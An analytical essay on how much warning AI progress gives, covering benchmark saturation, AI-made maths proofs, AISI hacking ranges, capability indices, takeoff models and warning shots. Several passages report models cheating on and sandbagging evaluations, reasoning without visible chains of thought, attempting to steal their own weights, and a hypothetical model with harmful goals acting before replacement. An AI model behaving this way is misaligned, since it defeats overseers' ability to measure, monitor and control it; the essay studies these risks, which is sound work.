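Once a model scores 97.6 per cent on a test, the test can barely measure further improvement, and researchers call it saturated. The revised tier has 43 problems, two of them public, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, and Epoch calculates its main scores on the private ones. A score of 97.6 per cent means 40 right out of 41, so a better model could gain only one more. A model with a 97.6 per cent chance of solving each problem would still get full marks 37 per cent of the time. A model that never fails would be less than three times as likely to get them, so even a perfect score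 would do little to distinguish the two, however much new mathematics the stronger one could do. Progress on the test also has to slow as scores near 100 per cent, and people could mistake that for AI approaching a ceiling.

A more basic limitation of Tier 4 is that it consists of problems people had already solved, because Epoch needed to know the answers. A perfect score would be remarkable for any one mathematician, but it wouldn't show that AI can do mathematics that mathematicians as a group can't. In the table above, this is a result at around 100, which both hypotheses predict.

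Only unsolved problems can do better, and Epoch keeps a separate collection of those, with specialist mathematicians and purpose-built programs to judge the answers. But by the time Tier 4 was saturated, AI was already solving famous open problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the run from May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists some of ten further problems that an internal OpenAI model solved, including one on quantum games that a friend of his had worked on as a student. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems that carry a million-dollar prize, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. (Williams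 counts 706 of them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives 377.)

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper.

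Other people confirmed the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that statement and not an easier one. Then several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy in case the original contained malicious code.

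Torres reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, a mathematician would need almost 14 years to read them. So in mathematics, evidence can be clear long before anyone understands it. Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so the proof makes it very hard to argue that AI can't surpass the best of them. But Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, so the result shows what an expert and an AI can do together. The October results are less famous but are better evidence about AI alone, because most of them came from a single prompt. Also, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague of Alessandro Masullo's posted a draft proof of about 940 pages that Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If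 Masullo can repair it, the Riemann hypothesis will turn out to have been within human reach, though the hundreds of other results would remain as evidence.

Almost nobody predicted when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The saturation of the Tier 4 benchmark was consistent with a proof arriving either two months or 24 years later.

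### Computer security

AISI measures hacking ability by building simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and telling models to break into them. Nobody gets hurt in a well-isolated simulation, but a model that succeeds has most of what it would need to attack a similar real network.

In April 2026, the hardest cyber range a model had solved was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The conditions were easy because the model started with access to the network and faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside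 their networks, but that nobody could say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so it might have done better with a higher limit.

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version did better a month later. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the April version had failed.

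AISI then spent five months building a network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many of the usual defensive recommendations and, unlike earlier ranges, has no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help.

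| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

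Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

The conditions in these runs also favoured the model. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company's network. A perfect record over 12 runs also doesn't mean that the model always succeeds, since a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5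 per cent chance of the same record.

Zero Energy is weak evidence that AI has passed human ceilings, because skilled human teams also break into well-defended networks. The danger comes mostly from the low price. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, a thousand attacks would cost $168,000 in computing, and somebody could run them all at once. No criminal group could hire human experts to do the same for that price. In computer security, AI therefore seems to have reached d, at least for unmonitored networks, without passing c.

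OpenAI's "Critical" threshold does not require a model to be better than the best human hackers. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at its launch, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both models. A developer and a government institute agreed that a model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance, while the question of ceilings stayed open.

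They didn't agree very early. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it within about a week, and AISI published the results some two weeks after that. GPT-6 Astra had been around since September. The safeguards on the public versions may have kept that delay from mattering much, but they don't protect anyone from a rival's model of equal ability. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. If that gap held, open models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, at most five months after the results came out. (It may not hold. AISI warns that its finding can't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.)

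The security company Irregular runs a harder test, called FrontierCyber, on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium and 39 per cent of the Hard, but none of the Elite. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the Easy challenges, 15 per cent of the Medium and 17 per cent of the Hard. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so human judgements of difficulty are an unreliable guide to what AI will do next. Still, FrontierCyber can show further progress, which Zero Energy no longer can, because no model has solved any of the Elite challenges.

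Security results are also easier to doubt than proofs. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to check what a model did before accepting that it succeeded. Models may also perform below their ability in tests, which makes a failure weaker evidence than a success.

### Does success in mathematics predict general ability?

If progress in mathematics reflects progress in AI generally, mathematics could provide harmless early evidence about AI as a whole. Yudkowsky reacted to Alpöge's proof as though it were such evidence. He called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", one named in advance, and compared the news to a private company announcing a huge stock of enriched uranium.

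That is a change of emphasis from 2017, when he argued that people can always decide afterwards that a feat was easier than it looked. Naming the feat in advance makes this harder, but the feat may still not mean what people thought, as happened with those who had named the world chess championship. The Riemann hypothesis is well known among people who worry about AI largely because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude evidently needed far less hardware, and Bostrom used the example to show the harm that a harmless-looking goal could do, not to estimate how much general intelligence the proof requires.

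A better reason to generalise from mathematics is that the systems doing it are general-purpose, unlike Deep Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model that scored nearly 98 per cent on Tier 4, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar games, and 100 per cent on a hacking test called ExploitBench. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly appears as a by-product of general gains in programming and in working independently.

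Williams counters that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. A plausible reason is that in mathematics, programming, hacking and games, a computer can check immediately whether an attempt has worked, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. They can't hold millions of weddings to train a model to plan them. Success in all four fields may therefore show only that AI becomes very good wherever it gets fast, reliable feedback.

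AI's abilities may be rising together, or the fields with fast feedback may be running ahead of the rest. Both explanations predict what has happened so far, and the evidence that best separates them tends to require giving AI real power. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose superhuman mathematics had a 90 per cent chance of appearing by now under the first explanation and a 60 per cent chance under the second. Observing it would favour the first by only 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of running a medium-sized company for a year better than the best human executives could if the first explanation is right, and a 5 per cent chance if the second is. Success would favour the first by 10 to 1, but the test would put the AI in control of a company for a year.

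The sceptical explanation is only partly reassuring, because some dangerous work, such as hacking, is in fields where feedback is fast. AI research is partly such a field, since researchers can often measure whether a change improved a model. Williams notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models, though nobody knows how close the resemblance is. An AI that could speed up AI research but not plan a wedding would not be superhuman in general, but it could still shorten the time until a generally superhuman AI existed.

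The mathematical results of 2026 are weak evidence that AI will soon be superhuman at everything, but fairly good evidence that its abilities are not capped at human level in any field where a computer can check the answers. They came too late to be an early warning for computer security. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in April, a month before the Erdős result, and AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy a week before Alpöge released his proof.

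### Evidence that can be both early and decisive

Evidence against a low ceiling on AI ability can be early and decisive when AI solves an unsolved problem whose answer is harmless and can be checked by a computer. Mathematics offers many such problems, and parts of computer science and engineering probably do too. Someone who doubts that AI can exceed people could pick a few now and write down how solving them would change their mind. The October results show that AI can solve many such problems within weeks, so the doubter would not have to wait long. But they would learn about only one field at a time. Someone who insists on seeing AI exceed the best humans in nearly every field will get decisive evidence only after AI has passed whatever level is dangerous in the fields that matter most.

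Evidence of a particular danger can convince people who disagree about how far AI will eventually go. They can choose a level of harm in advance and test for it in a simulation, as OpenAI and AISI did for hacking. The evidence comes early only if the test happens before release and the results come out before others build an equally capable model. Testers also need to start well ahead. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and AI solved it the first time AISI used it.

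AI research is the hardest field to test in this way. Unlike a simulated network, a better training method produced in a simulated research project is real, and the developer can use it the same day. The most convincing evidence that AI can do AI research better than people would be a period in which it did so, and by then progress would already be speeding up. Outsiders could learn something earlier if developers published figures such as how much of their research their models do and how much faster the work goes. Such figures would be open to dispute, and people who want decisive evidence would probably not accept them.

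## How smooth progress has been and how much warning it leaves

Arguments about how much time early evidence leaves often depend on whether AI progress is "gradual", which can mean slow, smooth or predictable. Speed is how much ability AI gains in a year. Progress is smooth if the gains come without large jumps. A particular ability is predictable if somebody can say in advance roughly when AI will have it.

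Smooth progress can leave little warning because it can also be very fast. AI's average score over many tests can also rise steadily while its success at one kind of work goes from very rare to common within a year, and people who watch only the average may not know in advance which year that will be.

### Distance divided by speed

If AI improves at a constant speed, the time between clear evidence and the point of no return is easy to work out:

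lead time = distance in ability between the two / speed of progress

Single tests tend to saturate within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If clear evidence of superhuman AI arrived 14 points before the point of no return, people would have a year of warning at that rate. They would have six months at twice that rate, and two years and four months at 6 points a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning.

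A jump also shortens the lead time, because it covers part of the distance at once. If 14 points remain and progress is 14 points a year, a jump of 6 points leaves 8 and cuts the lead time from twelve months to about seven. Doubling the speed instead would cut it to six months.

Nobody knows the true distance. Epoch has not marked any score as dangerous, and an average over many tests may be a poor guide to skill at hacking or persuasion. The formula is still useful because people can measure the speed and use it to calculate how large the distance would have to be for a given response to arrive in time.

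### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Many useful tasks consist of a long series of steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the result. If an AI gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. The success rate on the whole task can therefore rise sharply even if the error rate per step falls steadily, for example by half every six months.

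| Time | Errors per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 5% | 8% |
| 12 months | 2.5% | 28% |
| 18 months | 1.25% | 53% |
| 24 months | 0.6% | 73% |

A company that tried this AI at the start would have seen one success in 200 attempts and might reasonably have lost interest. A year later, the AI would be finishing more than a quarter of the tasks, though nothing unusual had happened in between. Someone who knew the error rate and the number of steps could have calculated every figure in the table, but outsiders rarely know either.

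The same arithmetic affects how long a task AI can manage. An AI that is 90 per cent reliable per step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps, and one that is 99 per cent reliable has an even chance of completing 69. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length. (The example assumes that one mistake is fatal. An agent that notices and fixes some of its mistakes does better, and learning to do that can produce a sharp rise of its own.)

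### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, which published Grace's reply to Yudkowsky, also looked for large jumps in the history of technology. Its researchers examined nearly 40 trends, such as the size of ships, the power of explosives and the time a message took to cross the Atlantic. They measured each jump by how many years of progress it equalled at the earlier rate. If the record for the longest bridge had been growing by a metre a year and a new bridge beat it by 30 metres, the jump would count as 30 years of progress.

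By 2020 the researchers had found ten jumps that were each worth more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain. About a third of the trends had at least one of the very large jumps. That share is probably higher than in a random sample of technologies, because the researchers looked for trends in which somebody suspected a jump. The study therefore partly supports Christiano's expectation that technology mostly improves in small steps, but it also shows that exceptions are not extremely rare.

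The history of technology is weaker evidence about AI than people sometimes suppose, because jumps are measured in years of earlier progress, and AI improves a lot in a year. At the current rate, the Epoch index would rise 140 points in ten years. The weakest model Epoch lists, a small chatbot from April 2023, scores 54, and the best scores 174. Going from one to the other overnight would have been a jump of less than nine years' progress. A six-month jump would be far too small for AI Impacts to count, but it could use up half of a one-year lead time. So the history of technology is a good reason not to expect a jump worth a century of progress, but AI could advance faster than a government can respond even without one.

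### The general index

The Epoch index rose very smoothly until the middle of 2026. The 13 record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 all lie within about 2 points (about two months of progress) of a straight line. Anyone who extended the line during that period would have made good forecasts.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 169, which put it two or three months ahead of the line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, a level the line would have reached in April 2027. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but say it is just one data point. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index within days, which makes it less likely that the jump was a quirk of one model. The scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so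 Fable 5.2's 6-point lead over the line may be somewhat smaller or larger, but it is nearly three times the line's worst earlier miss.

Between June and November the best score rose by 11.5 points, a rate of about 27 points a year. If that continued, it would almost exactly match the doubled rate in the example above, but five months is too short to establish a new rate.

A forecast made two years earlier could have been much further off. Adding the old rate of 6 points a year to the best score of 130 in June 2024 would have given about 144 for November 2026. That is 30 points too low, or five years of progress at the old rate. The first reasoning model brought a jump of several points, but most of the error came from the faster progress that followed. Even when progress is fairly smooth, a forecast can be far off because the rate can change.

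### The length of tasks

METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, since the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

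An emptysqua.re blog post reviewing METR's work gives time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is about 14 doublings in seven years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 far better than a straight line, with no evidence that growth was slowing.

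Progress looks less smooth over short periods. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 and called it an "on-trend improvement". Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 reached more than four times that length. Part of the difference arose because METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. But the trend had also steepened. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

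Forecasts of these results have varied in accuracy. Shortly before METR published its figure for Opus 4.6, a forecaster's followers on Twitter guessed 7.9 hours on average, which was a third too low. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, did better with a more careful method, using scores on other tests to predict 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before METR had tested it. METR's estimate was "at least 16 hours", with a range from 8.5 to 55, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Many guesses would have fallen within that range, but Donahue had a sound basis for his, the relationship between scores on other tests and task length in 14 earlier reasoning models.

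METR's tests then began to reach the limit of what they could measure. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In June 2026 it could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

When growth is fast, even large measurement errors shift the timeline by only a few months. METR (2026) estimates that better modelling might cut the measured time horizons of leading models by around 30 per cent, and cannot rule out a 60 per cent cut. With time horizons growing tenfold a year, a 60 per cent cut would delay the date at which AI reaches any given time horizon by less than five months. Having no measurements is worse, because people then can't tell whether the speed of progress has changed.

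### Paid freelance work

Automatically marked software tasks are tidier than most jobs. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced the test in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 per cent for November 2026.

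| Model | Release | Epoch index | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 159 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 158 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 41.3% |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came out 12 days apart with less than 5 points between them on the general index, and the success rate nearly doubled. It doubled again over the 5 points between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Some of the earlier rise came from better testing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the July round gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise the work.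 (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5.)

Whether this path was smooth depends on the scale. Suppose that in July somebody had extended the October and June results to November. If they assumed that the success rate would gain the same number of percentage points each month, they would have predicted about 25 per cent. If they assumed that the odds of success would grow by the same factor each month, they would have predicted about 42 per cent, which is almost exactly right. Odds are a sensible choice for a quantity that can't exceed 100 per cent, so somebody could reasonably have made the better forecast in July. It would have seemed bold, though, because none of the three sample projects by Fable 5 that the Center for AI Safety displayed that month would have passed as finished work. In September, GPT-6 Astra's 20.8 per cent was well below the roughly 30 per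 cent that the odds method gives for that month, so a forecaster who used it would have looked wrong until November.

Predicting which projects AI will manage next is even harder. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, so the example of the 50 steps is a better guide to coding than to freelance work in general. Models took minutes to finish some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Automated judging failed on the newest models, though it would give cheaper and faster warning if it worked. An automated judge tuned on earlier systems put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the human judges' figure. One reason is that GPT-5.5 had faked an architectural picture with an image generator, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D model.

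The November jump was uneven across other kinds of work too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 gained very little over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on some tests and a great deal on others, notably freelance work. Anthropic reports that the score on a simulated two-armed robot rose from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 to 64.9 per cent for Fable 5.2, while the score for operating a computer rose only from 83.5 to 89.3 per cent. The general index is smoother than most of its parts because it averages over such differences.

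One ability that matters for safety arrived years earlier than forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, an ability that makes it harder for people to check what a model is doing. A forecast had put this at 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but GPT-6 Astra probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes in September 2026. The estimate is rough because the model scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 tests, so the researchers had to invent longer ones and assume it would fail them. On the general index, the same model was only two or three months ahead of trend. Someone who relied on reading models' reasoning, and who planned by the general index, would have expected this ability much later than it arrived.

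### Gradual and too fast

A 2023 model of takeoff by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, contains no sudden leap in ability but still leaves little time. In a review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though every point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it.

Davidson ranks AI systems by the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. This measures ability, so it leaves out the time companies take to adopt AI. He thinks the transition requires between ten and a billion times as much adjusted computing power, most likely ten thousand times. He expected adjusted computing power to grow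 about tenfold a year for a while, and at that rate a ten-thousandfold increase would take four years. But as AI improves, it attracts more investment and does more of the research itself, so his typical estimate is about three years. He expects AI to become superhuman in nearly every field 1 to 12 months later.

The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 lesser ones, and many of their values are guesses. When Alexander changed them, the date of AGI moved easily, but the acceleration was harder to remove. Removing it required assuming, for example, that extra researchers add almost nothing or that a few slow tasks hold up everything else.

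Some of the dates already look too late, such as Davidson's guess that investors would start treating AI as a very big deal around 2034. His estimate that takeoff lasts three years could still be right, since takeoff can start early and take just as long. In practice, though, it is hard to tell when the three years begin. Fable 5.2 completes 41.3 per cent of one collection of freelance projects, which might suggest that AI has passed the 20 per cent mark at which they start. But those projects are all remote and self-contained, and Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees when they did real tasks from its work. Reasonable people could say that takeoff started in 2026 or that it has not started yet, and if it has, they may still disagree about it a year into the three.

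### AI that does AI research

The main reason to expect progress to speed up is that AI can do the work of improving AI. Davidson gives a rough calculation for the moment when AI can do all of it. Suppose 20,000 good researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. Allow for the problems becoming a hundred times harder, and the next doubling takes 4 million. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one, so a developer who had just trained the first such system could use a tenth of the same computers to run about 100 million copies. If each worked as well as a human researcher, they would do 4 million years of research in about two weeks. (Davidson says about a month.)

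The weak point is the assumption that 100 million researchers are 100 million times as useful as one. They would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments, and some experiments take months. Economists have a standard way to represent such bottlenecks, and Davidson uses a version of it. In a simple form,

research output = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where A is the amount of research labour, B is everything that extra labour can't replace, such as computing power, and ρ says how easily one can stand in for the other. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5. If B stays fixed and A grows a hundredfold, output grows 3.3 times, and no amount of extra labour can raise it more than fourfold. With ρ at −1, the limit is twofold.

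These limits are much lower than enthusiasts for an explosion in AI ability might expect, but progress within them could still be uncomfortably fast. At four times its current speed, the Epoch index would rise by 14 points in three months. Even at the twofold limit, a year's progress would take six months. B would not stay fixed for long if AI also helped people to design and build chips.

There is good evidence from 2026 that AI contributes to AI research, and weaker evidence about how much this speeds up progress. The most direct evidence of a speedup is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Clark describes Anthropic's Fable writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run a model. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for machine-learning experiments in which the model measures a result, tries a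 change and checks whether the change helped, and has found that it can direct more than a thousand other agents. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, considered it the automated research intern he had been waiting for. Even with many such interns, a laboratory can still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

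More computing power doesn't obviously explain the recent speed, because the general index started to rise faster just as growth in AI chips slowed. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Another possible explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth in task length to this method. Developers had spent little on it and could increase that spending very quickly, but only until it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The post therefore expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

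If reinforcement learning caused the speedup, the Epoch index's growth should slow to 14 points a year or less by the end of 2027. If AI research is speeding itself up, the index should keep pulling ahead of its old trend. The November scores slightly favour the second explanation. Another year of results would probably show which is right, but if the distance is 14 points, that year would use up all the lead time.

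### Counting back from the danger

A smooth trend makes it much less likely that AI will go from harmless to dangerous between one release and the next. It also lets a government plan, although officials can't determine from the trend alone at what level they must act. If they decide that they must act before AI reaches 190 on the Epoch index, they can expect to have a little over a year from November 2026 if scores rise 14 points a year, or about seven months at twice that rate.

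Officials who need three years to respond have to start when the best AI is still 42 points below the dangerous level at the current rate of progress, or 84 points below it at double that rate. Few people look for danger that far ahead. GPT-4 was the best model on the index in November 2023, three years before Fable 5.2 came out, with a score of 126. If a system as capable as Fable 5.2 had marked the point of no return, these officials would have needed clear evidence when GPT-4 was the best AI they could examine.

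## Whether a recognised warning event would come first

A warning shot is an AI event that causes or nearly causes harm, falls short of catastrophe and alerts people to a larger danger. Few officials will start preparing three years early because of a score on an index, but a disaster might persuade them. Harm from AI can get the attention of people who have never heard of a benchmark, and it can shorten R, the time a response takes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States took about six weeks to enact the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance.

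In a list of his opinions published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that a warning event will come before the point of no return. He counts only an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI safety as much as 9/11 frightened them about terrorism, or as COVID-19 frightened them in March 2020.

The main reason to expect a recognised warning event is that AI systems still fail in bizarre and uncoordinated ways, and their abilities are improving faster than their worst mistakes are disappearing. Some system might therefore be capable enough to plan something horrible but too foolish to wait until nobody could stop it. A more calculating system might also act early, because developers will probably replace it soon. Suppose a model with harmful goals has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding now, and a 1 per cent chance of still being in use when success would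 be certain. Acting now gives the model better odds, but it would still fail 98 per cent of the time, and people would then have their warning. Acting early makes less sense if the model expects later models to share its goals, since they could succeed where it would probably fail.

Alexander, however, expects people to be slow to give AI control of anything very dangerous. A superintelligence might exist in a laboratory before any AI controls a system whose failure would shock the public, and it would be clever enough to wait before acting. Companies and journalists can dismiss smaller failures, such as a self-driving car crash, as ordinary bugs.

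These arguments are mostly about AI acting on its own, but Alexander's definition would also cover a terrorist attack that depended on AI, which requires no scheming by the machine. That makes 50 per cent look reasonable, perhaps even low. Others are much more doubtful. Someone at MIRI once gave a 12 per cent chance to a smaller event, about as sudden as 9/11 and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, which would mean roughly 300 deaths. (The same person warned that the number was unstable and that colleagues would give totally different ones.)

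Even if Alexander is right, the chance of a usable warning is below 50 per cent. Suppose that a warning shot, if it happens, is equally likely to come at any time in the ten years before the point of no return. If a response takes three years, 30 per cent of warning shots come too late, which leaves a 35 per cent chance of a usable one. If the shock cuts the response time to one year, the chance is 45 per cent. Both figures assume that people respond sensibly.

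### How small failures become normal

Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that people have to infer that an event was a warning shot. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so people can disagree about whether it was proof of danger or a minor bug. People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot have usually not said what would count as one, so they haven't committed to changing their minds after any particular event.

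Branwen's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Everyone knew it could do neither, so the threats were funny, as a small child's would be. Microsoft patched the chatbot, people made jokes and songs about it, and hardly anyone was alarmed when later models imitated Sydney. Branwen points out that a child's threats are funny because nearly all children grow up into decent adults, but nobody has that assurance about AI.

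Accident investigators call the general pattern normalisation of deviance. Before the Challenger disaster, several space shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, and managers gradually came to accept the damage. But a short run of harmless near misses is weak evidence of safety. If each near miss had a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a disaster, ten in a row would still pass harmlessly 82 per cent of the time. At twenty near misses a year, the chance of a disaster within the year would be 33 per cent.

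In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was a "collective shrug". They accept that the incidents were rare and the tests contrived. But they don't expect harm to grow in proportion to ability, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Until an escape attempt succeeds, people may therefore dismiss each slightly more competent one as old news.

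One AI safety researcher said in advance that catching a model bypassing security measures to copy itself out of its developer's computers would be an adequate warning. Anthropic later reported that Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and a reader complained that nobody seemed to care. The indifference was partly reasonable, because this incident was weaker than the one the researcher had described: Anthropic had staged an easy opportunity, and Claude could not really have escaped. But a real attempt would now be less surprising, so people might react less strongly to it.

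### Learning the wrong lesson

Even a clear disaster might not be much use as a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not fail clumsily enough to give people a second chance, so any disaster that serves as a warning will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. People may then fix the problem with that weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, companies could argue that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

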